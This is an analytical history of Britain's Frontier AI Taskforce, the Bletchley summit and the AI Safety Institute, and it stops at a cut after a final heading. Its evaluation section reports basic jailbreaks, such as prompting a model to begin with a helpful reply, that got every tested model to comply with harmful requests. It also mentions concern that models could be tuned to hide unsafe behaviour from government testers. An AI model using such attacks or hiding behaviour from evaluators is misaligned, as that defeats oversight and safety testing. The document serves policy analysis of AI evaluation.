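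The published record does not show which parts of the Taskforce's design were Matt Clifford's. He was an adviser during the weeks when its purpose was changing, in a role that was to last until it had a chair. He had relevant experience as co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which invests in new companies, and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the government's agency for high-risk research. From August he was also Sunak's representative for the summit, and in September he became vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. Hogarth presented these overlapping jobs as a sign of good coordination.

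The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced the board's seven initial members in its first progress report on 7 September. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning. Paul Christiano had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, which tried to make such models do what people intend, before co-founding the Alignment Research Center. Three members came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Clifford.

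The security officials could supply the secret knowledge that some tests require. Hogarth told the Lords that companies had been working on such questions without help from government experts.

Hogarth changed the Taskforce's name from "Foundation Model" to "Frontier AI" in the same report, citing the risks of the most capable systems. The new name suited a testing team better than it suited the original programme to use large models in hospitals and schools. That programme officially continued, and techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a summary for the technology industry, still listed finding new uses for AI in public services among the Taskforce's tasks. Hogarth told the Lords that the opportunities would come after the security risks, and called this "a sequencing challenge". He mentioned no public service pilots in either of his progress reports, although ministers had expected the first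 pilots by late October.

### How the Taskforce counted its progress

Hogarth chose an unusual measure, the research team's total years of experience in frontier AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) used it again in its second progress report on 30 October. Hogarth compared the report to a start-up's update for its investors.

| Measure | June 2023 | Early September | 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|
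| Combined experience in frontier AI | 3 years | Over 50 years | 150 years |
| Researchers with that experience | 1 | 10 | No headcount given |
| Partner organisations | None | 4, plus 2 in discussion | 11 |
| Computing power | No dedicated supply | Help from Downing Street's data science team | The same, with a supercomputer on the way |

The total adds up each person's years of experience, so one veteran can count for as much as several recent graduates. Ten people had 50 years between them, an average of about five each. At that average, 150 years would have meant about thirty researchers by the end of October, but a few senior recruits could have produced the same total with far fewer people. The Taskforce's claim to have "tripled the capacity" of the team appears to refer to the same increase, from 50 to 150 years.

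Hogarth also did not explain how he counted people who worked for the Taskforce part-time or kept other jobs. Yarin Gal, the research director, remained an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, was helping to plan the research before the summit. In October the Taskforce recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI, where she had led work on governing artificial general intelligence, and Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, who had led a very large public exercise in attacking chatbots to find their flaws. The team was clearly much stronger than in June, but the total is a poor guide to how many people worked there on a given day.

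Hogarth used the word "partner" a little more loosely in the October report than in the September one. In September he announced partnerships with ARC Evals, Trail of Bits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for AI Safety, and said the Taskforce would be "engaging with" Redwood Research and the think tank RAND. By the end of October he counted both as partners, along with Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, Apollo Research and OpenMined.

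These organisations brought skills that ten recruits could not have covered. ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release for the ability to copy themselves and adapt. Trail of Bits was a cybersecurity firm, and Apollo Research studied whether models might deceive the people in charge of them. The Collective Intelligence Project lent the Taskforce two of its founders to design tests of social effects. Partnerships were the quickest way to have results to show by November, but they left some of the expertise outside the Taskforce.

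The Taskforce was slower to get computing power. In September it was relying on Downing Street's data science team for the computing its researchers needed to adapt models and examine how they worked. In its October report, it celebrated Isambard-AI, a supercomputer planned for the University of Bristol and funded from the separate computing budget, as a change in what its researchers could do. But the machine had not yet been built, and Donelan told MPs in December that it would start running the following summer. The Taskforce also lacked full access to models. At the end of October, Hogarth said it was still working with the companies to "secure" the access they had promised in June.

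### What needed a Prime Minister

Officially, Sunak's backing did not exempt the Taskforce from the normal rules. Hogarth wrote in his first progress report that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". Munby was answerable for its spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and DSIT's policy on conflicts of interest covered every appointment. Sunak's support also did not solve the problem of pay. Hogarth told the Lords that private companies were offering some candidates ten times as much, and wrote in October that the Taskforce could compete only on "mission".

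Sunak also helped in other ways. Only he could release one of his own senior staff. He had met the heads of the three companies and announced their promise of access himself, and a chief executive has more reason to agree when a Prime Minister asks than when a departmental official does. His office provided the early computing power. GCHQ's director joined the board, though the Technology Secretary has no authority over GCHQ. The date of Sunak's summit gave everybody a deadline. A department could have obtained most of these things eventually, but it would have had to bargain for each one.

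Sunak's part in recruiting researchers is less clear. Hogarth could tell candidates that he worked for the Prime Minister, which presumably helped. But the people he thanked in October were AI researchers who had urged others in their networks to join and had used up goodwill with their own companies' leaders to promote the Taskforce. This kind of recruiting depended on Hogarth's standing in the field.

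DSIT could have managed much of the rest. Donelan had hired Rajkumar before Hogarth arrived, and the department's officials negotiated the terms on conflicts of interest and planned the Bristol supercomputer. By December the department had about 120 people in dedicated AI teams, out of a little over 2,000 staff. But DSIT itself existed because of Sunak's interest, as he had created it only that February.

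Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had worked on machine learning at Amazon, told the Lords he had concluded there that new technology needs a sponsor at the very top of an organisation. He described two ways for a company to bring it in. It can place specialists in the teams that do the daily work, which produces tools that people use, or it can put them in a central group, which learns faster but struggles to pass on what it knows. Sunak's government had chosen a central group. Lawrence's reasoning suggests that this would bring quick progress on evaluation but have little effect on hospitals or call centres, which is roughly what had happened by October.

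### Haste and a small circle

Members of the Lords committee were polite about the Taskforce but doubted that it had the right mix of people. Harding pointed out that the advisory board included no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Witnesses had cited Britain's rules on fertility research as a model, and she reminded Hogarth that a philosopher, Mary Warnock, had led the inquiry behind them. She thought he was building a team from a single discipline. Lawrence asked why the work was not in the Ministry of Defence if security was the priority. In the United States, the deputy defence secretary led a similar task force. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, in which Hogarth had invested, welcomed Hogarth's appointment but wanted the government to back small, open models as France was doing.

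That overlap was one of several. Faculty's chief executive had praised the £100 million in the government's April press release. Hogarth had owned shares in Faculty, Clifford had invested in it too, and it became a Taskforce partner in the autumn. According to *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Clifford has since sold his stake in Faculty, but he was also an investor in Plural, Hogarth's fund. Christiano sat on the board while ARC Evals, which had grown out of the centre he co-founded, was a partner. These ties are not evidence of a corrupt decision, but they do mean that the people choosing the experts, the experts and the firms they might assess often knew one another already.

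Donelan answered this criticism in December, telling MPs that the people who truly understood frontier AI would reportedly fit into "one train carriage", so anyone worth hiring would have some conflict of interest. She also argued that Britain could not wait for a law, which usually took about a year, because the next models would arrive within six months. Hogarth's defence was that a start-up that tries to do everything at once tends to achieve nothing. He asked the Lords for patience after eleven weeks, and reminded them that the WannaCry cyberattack had cost the health service £90 million and disrupted more than 80 hospital trusts.

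The argument from scarcity is persuasive for researchers, who were few and had better-paid offers. It is weaker for the advisory board, because Britain had plenty of ethicists and charities, and giving one of them a seat would hardly have slowed the recruitment of engineers. Sunak also created some of the urgency himself by choosing the date of the summit, but he did not control the companies' schedules. The Taskforce expected a handful of companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024, and a slower process might have missed those models.

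Clifford's later career has raised further questions about conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about Clifford's appointment to a global lobbying role at Anthropic. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA "a clear conflict of interest". He resigned from ARIA three days later, saying he did not want the new job to distract from the agency's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The appointment cannot show that he favoured Anthropic in 2023, but it helps to explain why MPs wanted more than private assurances.

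Munby had a reason to keep the size and progress of Hogarth's share sales private. But she could have published the rules he agreed to in the summer of 2023, including the fixed sale price she described to MPs that December, without delaying any appointments. The need for speed therefore does not explain the delay in publishing his terms.

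## What did the Bletchley Park summit add?

Sunak promised a summit in June 2023 but gave no date. On 24 August the government announced that it would take place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London that is now a museum (Bletchley Park, 2023). Officials then had about ten weeks to agree a text with other governments, persuade leaders and chief executives to come, and make sure the Taskforce had something to show them.

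### Working to a date

Officials published the summit's scope on 25 September, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023). Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that by mid-October officials had sent a draft communiqué to the countries attending and hoped to settle its wording by 25 October. Britain wanted a joint position that singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, while the European Commission wanted any agreement to fit the AI law that the EU was then negotiating. The schedule gave diplomats a week or two to settle differences that they can argue over for years.

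The AI companies faced the same deadline. Britain pressed them to publish their safety policies for the summit, and the biggest all did so, "even Meta", according to *On the UK Summit*, a commentary written just afterwards. Anthropic had published its policy in September, so the summit may not have prompted all of them. It would have been awkward for the others to publish nothing when their executives were about to attend.

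The Taskforce also needed something to present at the summit, and its researchers opened the event with a series of demonstrations. The AI Safety Institute later described these as part of an effort to ground the discussion in evidence.

Setting a public date was also risky for Sunak. Key delegates did not confirm until very late, according to *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023), an assessment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. A week before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023) had called Sunak's attempt to lead the world's response to AI bold and risky.

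### The Royal Society speech

On 26 October Sunak announced the institute at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He said companies should not be left "marking their own homework", because they did not always understand what their models might become able to do and competition gave them a reason to hurry.

Sunak also argued against legislation on the grounds that too little was known about AI. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", partly because his government preferred to encourage innovation and partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. At the summit he repeated that testing had to come before regulation, but he did not say how much the government would need to learn first. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that ministers planned no AI bill for the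 next session of Parliament, which polls suggested could be the government's last.

Sunak's argument is a good one against detailed rules on how to build a model, but a weaker one against a duty to disclose information. A government can demand information about a model it does not understand, and that is when it needs the information most. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the federal government when they were training potentially dangerous models, and to share safety test results before release. In the March white paper, Sunak's own ministers had suggested a duty to report very large training runs. If they had introduced one, the institute would have had a legal right to some of the information it had to request.

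Sunak told his audience that losing control of AI was not something people "need to be losing sleep over right now". He spent much of the rest of the speech on supercomputers, productivity and a further £100 million for applying AI to previously incurable diseases. He wanted the summit to produce the first international statement on AI's risks and a global expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. British officials had already put both ideas to other countries, so he was raising expectations for proposals that were well advanced. On the same day, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that the summit would not produce a new regulatory framework but could be an important first step.

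### China and the Bletchley Declaration

Some people thought Sunak should have excluded China. He replied in the speech that no serious strategy for AI was possible "without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. On 1 November, China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, India, 25 other countries and the European Union.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories recognised both immediate and longer-term risks from AI and promised to work together to identify and reduce them. They also gave the developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The wording became a little milder during the negotiations, as the "potentially dangerous" capabilities that companies were to measure and monitor in the October draft became "potentially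 harmful" ones in the final text. The reference to possible "catastrophic" harm remained.

None of this obliged any country to do anything specific. The declaration was valuable mainly because rival governments had signed the same description of the problem. Five months earlier, Sunak had been reluctant to say whether he himself believed in an existential risk. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he said that those who had opposed inviting China, and those who had thought it would never agree to anything, were "wrong".

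China did not attend the summit's second day, which Britain reserved for a smaller group of countries "with shared values" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). Governments and companies discussed testing that day.

### How binding was the testing agreement?

Sunak called the second day's result a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement that Britain issued as chair of the session, sets out the agreement. Ten countries and the European Union took part, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

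Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Governments said they "plan", "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own testing capability, and "will plan" to share results with countries where a model will be available, if they can do so safely. Developers accepted a responsibility to conduct safety tests but did not promise in the statement to give any government a particular model by a particular date. There was no penalty for a company that refused and no body to check whether companies had cooperated. The most definite commitment was Britain's, to have the institute's evaluations ready for the next generation of models.

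The summit also gave Britain no new claim on American companies. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed "within their countries". Most of the participating companies were American, so the main responsibility fell to the United States. Britain, like other countries where people used the models, could still rely on its existing right to protect its citizens.

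Companies had probably agreed to more in private than the statement records. Sunak welcomed their agreement "to deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised early or priority access in June, and Sunak did not explain how the new agreement differed (Perrigo, 2023, *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, TIME). He also did not say whether governments would receive the models' weights or only be able to query them through an ordinary interface. The UK government's founding paper for the institute, published the same day, was more cautious than his speech. It states that the companies had pledged access to the Taskforce and that ministers "will seek" the same for its successor.

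Richard Marles, Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, welcomed the partnership but warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". His comment appears among the endorsements in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

The agreement was a statement of intent with no legal force, but it had some practical use. Companies that had not been part of the June promise, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, had now publicly accepted that governments should have a role in testing. An official asking one of them for access to a model could point to the statement, and a refusal would be embarrassing. This pressure depends on someone senior being willing to apply it.

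### Making the Taskforce permanent

Before the summit began, ministers had decided to replace the Taskforce. Alvarez Pineiro (2023) reported on 11 October, in *Downing Street to pitch AI Safety Institute at global summit*, that Britain would propose an institute that grew out of the Taskforce. Sunak launched the institute on the summit's last day.

Hogarth remained chair of the institute, the Taskforce's researchers became the core of its staff, and the advisory board continued under another name. The institute would look for a chief executive. The largest change was to its remit. Policy teams elsewhere in DSIT took over finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capability, which had been the Taskforce's purpose in April. The institute kept the safety research and the evaluations, and gained a third task, sharing information about frontier AI among governments,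 companies and researchers.

Ministers promised to fund the institute each year at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, as long as it could show it still needed the money. The founding paper gave no figure for that level. In the paper, the government also promised the institute priority access to its new network of supercomputers, which it valued at £300 million.

The institute was "permanent" only in a limited sense. The government created it without an act of Parliament, so a later government could close or reshape it without one, as had happened to the Vaccine Taskforce. The promised funding ran well beyond the next election, but ministers cannot bind their successors' budgets. The public launch did, however, make closing the institute more awkward. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI endorsed it by name, and it began with agreed partnerships with the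 new American institute and the government of Singapore. Other governments were less committed, and Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice".

### What would have happened without the summit?

Several of the results that Sunak announced on 2 November had been under way for some time.

| Result | Before the summit | At the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Promises from three companies in June | More companies accepted government testing in principle |
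| The British institute | A funded Taskforce with a research team | A launch date, foreign partners and endorsements |
| The Bletchley Declaration | A draft among governments by mid-October | Agreement by 28 countries and the EU |
| Scientific report on AI risk | A British proposal for an annual report | Agreement to nominate experts, with Yoshua Bengio as chair |
| Later summits | A British wish to meet every six months | South Korea and France agreed to host |

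The first two would probably have continued in some form without a summit, because the Taskforce already had its money and the companies' pledges. It could have tested models without becoming an institute. The government seems to have converted it in November, rather than a year or two later, because Sunak wanted something to show his summit guests and had perhaps a year left before an election. This is an inference from the timing, because ministers have not published the advice behind the decision.

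The summit did lead to the declaration and the scientific report, because officials had drafted and proposed them in advance for it. For the report, Bengio would lead a group of academics in summarising existing research, with experts nominated by the attending countries and a secretariat inside the British institute. The report would make no policy recommendations, which made it easier for governments with opposing policies to support. It also gave the institute a reason to stay in contact with all of them.

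In London that week, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute, but it did not result from the summit. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had informed Britain of its plans months earlier and had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit. Anand Menon, a politics professor who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, thought the American announcements had "cut across" Sunak's attempt to show that Britain was in the lead.

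### What observers made of it

Gill judged the summit a success relative to expectations, writing that two weeks earlier the same package would have been "the upper end of plausible outcomes". But he also thought that British influence on AI might already have peaked, because most of the leading companies were American, and that other countries had humoured Britain's claim to leadership as much as they had embraced it.

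*The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) was more enthusiastic, calling the summit "a major diplomatic achievement". Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He acknowledged that his staff had helped Britain prepare the summit and had argued for testing before release. He also wrote that 28 governments, including China, Brazil, India and Indonesia, had signed the commitment on testing. None of those four is on the official list of participants in that commitment. He appears to have confused the broad, vague declaration with the testing statement, which was a little more specific but had the support of far fewer governments.

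Perrigo's description of the progress as "limited, but meaningful" fits the documents better. Officials did not try to agree on enforceable rules at Bletchley, so the lack of them is a reason to criticise Sunak's aims rather than how the summit went. Menon worried that the summit might become "a triumph of style over substance" if Britain did not follow it up.

### Did fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

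Many critics had objected to the summit's focus before it opened. At a Royal Society event on 25 October, reported in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* (2023), Ben Brooks of Stability AI complained that the government had focused on "a small basket of speculative risks" while neglecting everyday ones. Gina Neff of Cambridge University said the summit would not discuss whether a few companies would control the infrastructure of the future economy. Others raised the treatment of the workers who label training data. Andrew Pakes of the trade union Prospect pointed out that the government had not invited unions, although employers were already using AI to recruit and discipline staff.

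Some people at Bletchley itself made similar complaints. Vidushi Marda of REAL ML, a non-profit, asked why most of the civil society delegates were British or American if the conversation was global. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group, saw "a complete industry capture of this conversation".

The government could reply that its concerns went beyond catastrophe. The institute was also meant to test for harms to society, and the government's paper on AI risks covered disinformation, market power and jobs as well as loss of control. Kak herself thought the scope had widened late on, and she welcomed the declaration's attention to near-term harms. Harris, speaking at the American embassy, pressed for action on "the full spectrum" of risks. Ministers could also defend the division of labour as sensible, because existing regulators already dealt with discrimination and unfair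 dismissal, while hardly anybody outside the companies was testing whether frontier models could help people make weapons.

This answers the complaint about subject matter fairly well. No critic quoted by Perrigo or Computer Weekly named a programme on present harms that had lost money to the Taskforce. But the division of labour relied on regulators who, as ministers had admitted in March, often lacked expertise in AI. The complaints about power are harder to answer. A test can show whether a model gives biased answers, but not whether too few companies own the best models, and unions had no seat from which to raise that question.

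Ministers also had concerns other than catastrophe. At a reception at Google DeepMind on the eve of the summit, Donelan told technology executives that the biggest risk was "missing out on all these incredible opportunities". Her remark gave people worried about extinction and people worried about workplace surveillance reason to doubt that she shared their priorities.

### The summits after Bletchley

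Sunak had hoped for a series of safety summits. The next one, in Seoul in May 2024, stayed closer to his agenda than later ones did. Britain co-hosted it while he was still Prime Minister, and sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. But South Korea gave innovation and inclusion the same prominence as safety.

France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and President Macron used it to promote investment. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. Britain, now under Starmer, joined the United States in declining to sign the final declaration, partly because, it said, the text did not deal adequately with national security. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with the themes of people, planet and progress.

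The summits' focus on safety faded as Britain's control over the agenda declined, which suggests that the focus depended a good deal on the first host. But the change of government in Washington and growing competition for investment also weakened it, and might have done so even if Britain had run the whole series. Bengio's report was more durable. His group produced an interim version for Seoul and the full one shortly before Paris, with its secretariat still in the British institute.

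## What could the institute do by the time Sunak left office?

Sunak left office in July 2024, eight months after founding the institute. By then it had published test results for five models, tested at least two others before their release and released its testing software for free. No other government could do as much, but nearly all of this work depended on the cooperation of AI companies.

### Staff, pay and money

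In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers in early February and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The team had 168 years of combined experience in frontier AI, up from 150 in October. If the 168 years belonged to those 23 researchers, they averaged about seven years each, and at that average the October team probably had about twenty people. By 20 May the team had passed 30, according to Hogarth's *Fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024).

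The institute's senior recruits were more impressive than its headcount. Geoffrey Irving, who joined as a research director, had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When Hogarth began hiring in July 2023, a potential recruit told him that he might get good people but doubted he would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had worked with DeepMind since its early days, joined to lead research on AI's effects on society. Jade Leung became chief technology officer in May.

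These people gave up a good deal of money. Perrigo (2024) reported in *Jade Leung* that Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI. An employer that pays far below the market may struggle to keep its staff. Two early recruits had already stepped back by February, though nothing suggests that pay was the reason. David Krueger returned to academia after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury agreed to find "other ways of collaborating". Hogarth attributed both changes to their other work.

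TIME put the institute's public funding at £100 million, around ten times the budget of its American counterpart. That comparison may overstate Britain's advantage, because the £100 million was the Taskforce's starting fund and had no stated period for spending it. *Safety first?* (2024), a commentary from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, estimated that established systems of safety regulation typically cost more than £100 million a year to run. The money was generous for a research team but would not have funded a regulator for long.

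The institute could begin with little computing power of its own because the companies ran the models on their own machines. Hogarth's May report mentioned £1.5 billion of government investment in AI computing, but that was for government and universities generally. Examining the weights of a frontier model would have been far more demanding. According to TIME, the institute still lacked the infrastructure, expertise and access to do so six months after Sunak's defeat.

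### The first published evaluation

The institute published its first test results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, on 20 May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The paper covers five large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which were already in public use when the researchers tested them in April. The researchers identified the models only by colour, so readers could not tell which company's model had done badly, but they sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model.

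| Area | What the researchers asked of the models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Solve security puzzles: 83 aimed at school pupils, 12 at university students and 10 written specially | The best models solved over half of the school puzzles but struggled with the university ones |
| Chemistry and biology | Answer more than 600 unpublished questions written by experts | Most models did about as well as human experts |
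| Autonomy | Complete computing tasks that take an expert less than an hour, or between four and 20 hours | Two models completed 20 to 40 per cent of the short tasks; none completed a long one |
| Safeguards | Respond to harmful requests, with and without attempts to trick the model | Under attack, every model complied with almost every request at least once in five attempts |

In the security puzzles, a model had to find a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking a code or querying a server. The researchers gave it tools for writing and running programs and counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts. Because the public puzzles and their answers might have appeared in the models' training data, the institute wrote ten of its own. The models did about as well on those, so they were probably not just recalling solutions, though ten puzzles is a small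 sample.

The chemistry and biology result was the most newsworthy, but it needs the most caution. The human experts could search the web and take up to an hour over each question, which made it a fair test of the models. But only eleven people answered the advanced biology questions, three each answered those on advanced chemistry and laboratory automation, and two answered those on basic biology. The institute also used a language model to mark the answers. The model marked wrong answers as correct less than 1 per cent of the time, but it agreed only moderately with human markers about which answers were partly right.

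A person who can get good answers about chemistry is still some way from making a weapon. The institute acknowledged that it had tested knowledge and said it wanted to test longer scientific planning next. It was already running "human uplift" studies, which are randomised trials of how much better people perform a task with an AI system's help. It was also working with government experts to test for the dangers most relevant to national security. Ministers had argued that only a state could do that kind of testing, and the public had not yet seen any results from it.

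Models often failed the short computing tasks through small mistakes such as faulty code. On the long ones they made sensible plans but did not check their work. Such failures can come from poor tools as well as a weak model, so the institute tested its own tools on GAIA, a public benchmark. The tools scored 25 per cent, against 32 per cent for the best entry, so the institute's results were probably close to the best anyone could have got from the models that spring.

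The safeguards result was the most awkward for the companies, which had trained their models to refuse dangerous requests. The institute's attacks were fairly basic. In one well-known attack, the user tells the model to begin its reply with words that suggest it is happy to help. Even without an attack, one model complied with up to 28 per cent of the institute's own set of harmful requests. The attacks did little to reduce the accuracy of the models' answers to harmless questions on similar subjects, so a successful attacker might well get correct information.

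None of the published results covered harm to society, although that was one of the institute's areas of testing. These results are now out of date. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier models by 2026 and had warned that one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

### Inspect and the San Francisco office

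The researchers ran the tests on Inspect, a platform the institute had built. Testers can use it to set tasks for a model, give the model tools and grade what it does. In May 2024 the institute released the code for anybody to use or alter. Hogarth hoped that a shared tool would help companies, universities and other governments coordinate their work.

In a review of its first year that November, the AI Safety Institute reported that other governments and some of the leading developers were using Inspect, and it added dozens of ready-made tests. TIME also found the tool popular with businesses and governments. Inspect is better evidence of the institute's competence than its staff's years of experience, because outsiders chose to use it without having to. The institute kept many of its test questions private so that they would not end up in the training data of the models it meant to test.

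On the day it published the evaluation, the institute also announced an office in San Francisco, where it wanted to work closely with the American institute and recruit people who would not move to London. It had not yet advertised any jobs there, so the office added nothing to what the institute achieved under Sunak. In April Britain and the United States had agreed to make their testing work compatible and to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. A similar but looser partnership with Canada followed in May.

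### What "early or priority access" meant

When Sunak announced in June 2023 that the companies had promised "early or priority access", a small team in Downing Street was still working out what that meant. Officials had agreed on the phrase with the companies but not the technical details, according to TIME, which gives the fullest account of the talks. The companies might hand over the weights, which would let researchers study a model's inner workings. They might install models on government computers secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets or biological weapons. Or they might keep the models on their own machines and only give the government a connection, which would let the companies watch its tests.

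British officials asked for the models' weights, which strained relations with the companies. The weights were the companies' most valuable property, and the companies had spent millions of dollars protecting them from thieves. They also feared that if they gave the weights to one government, others would demand them too, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon realised they could run the tests they wanted by typing questions into a model, as an ordinary user does. They dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

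Asking for the model weights was a mistake as a negotiating tactic, because it used up goodwill on something the team did not yet know how to use, but wanting them was not unreasonable. Irving later told TIME that ruling out dangerous behaviour with more confidence would take experiments that only the companies could do, given the institute's access at the time. He said that if the institute needed the weights in future, it would ask again, "more intensely".

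The officials still worried about being watched. Some researchers feared that a company that saw the government's questions might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests on their servers and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models.

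The institute still had to find a way to test a model's knowledge of secret subjects without mentioning them. Irving's answer was to ask about harmless subjects that require the same skills. He argued that a model that can plan advanced experiments on a safe virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it cannot show whether the model would refuse the dangerous request, so testers have to examine safeguards separately. The arrangement also relied on trust, and TIME does not describe any way for Britain to check that a company was keeping no logs. The state's secret knowledge could still help testers choose their questions and judge the answers, but the companies controlled the machines, which limited how directly testers could use that knowledge.

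### Which models did the institute test before release?

Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that the institute had begun testing "models from leading AI companies" before their release, but did not name them. The institute chose which models to test by estimating how dangerous they might be, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how many people could use them. It had conceded that it could not test every released model and would concentrate on the most advanced.

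Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty, an AI company with contracts at the institute, worried about a testing backlog. In a newspaper interview that Faculty republished, he suggested the institute should set standards for other governments and companies to test against, rather than try to test everything itself. The advice was reasonable, although firms like his stood to gain from it.

The companies, too, wanted the institute to work faster, according to a February Financial Times report cited in Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. They also wanted it to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. Their questions show that, three months after Bletchley, the two sides had not agreed what would happen after a bad result.

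In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing of a model, Gemini, before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had yet to give access to unreleased models. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited the claim in May as a sign that voluntary agreements were "fraying". In its report of 28 May, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the suggestions a major concern "if accurate" and asked the government to name any company that had refused.

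The government never gave a clear answer under Sunak. Donelan told MPs that spring that the institute was testing models "both pre and post deployment", according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes debates, but she would not confirm which ones. The committee published the government's reply to its report in January 2025, after Labour took power. The new government said many details of its work with developers were commercially sensitive, according to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a lawyer's summary. Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, from another law firm, adds that officials were still working to secure agreements on access.

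Other evidence supports part of the Politico story. TIME's sources later confirmed that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release and said it had found no significant new risks. In May 2024 Hogarth mentioned only one such test, which the Chancellor had announced in the March Budget, and did not name the frontier model involved. It was probably Gemini Ultra, which Google released in February. Hogarth also claimed "real engagement" from the leading companies and promised to say more later.

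The evidence that the other companies refused is weaker. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about government tests of unannounced products, so silence in April could mean that tests were under way. Any delay at Anthropic was short. It released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, two weeks before the election, and disclosed that the institute had tested it beforehand. OpenAI made a similar disclosure about its o1 model, which came out after Sunak had left. No comparable announcement from Meta is on record for 2024.

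The committee thought that a refusal would break the agreement made at Bletchley. The written statement was too vague to be broken that way, though a refusal would certainly have contradicted Sunak's account of it. By November 2024 the institute had evaluated 16 models, at least three of them before release. Most of its early testing was therefore on models that the public could already use, which helped it track the technology but would have come too late to prevent a dangerous launch.

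### What happened when a test found something?

The institute had no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or attach conditions to one. People close to the companies told the Financial Times that the tests did not oblige the companies to change or postpone anything, according to China Daily. The government said it would share its findings where appropriate and "would expect [the companies] to take any relevant action ahead of launching", as quoted in MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. It did not say what it would do if a company launched without doing so.

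Ministers could have embarrassed a company by publishing a bad result, but that would have put future access at risk. After the dispute over weights, officials believed it was better to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them. Irving told TIME that it was hard to avoid this kind of relationship in a "purely voluntary regime". A body that depends on companies' cooperation can become unwilling to criticise them without anyone intending it.

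No published evidence from Sunak's time in office shows that a developer changed a model before release because of a British test. Outsiders cannot tell whether any did, because the institute often did not publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Both reasons are plausible, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon would itself be dangerous. But the secrecy would also hide a finding that a company had ignored. There is some evidence of changes from later. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed, according to CEPA.

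### Praise from the companies, criticism from outside

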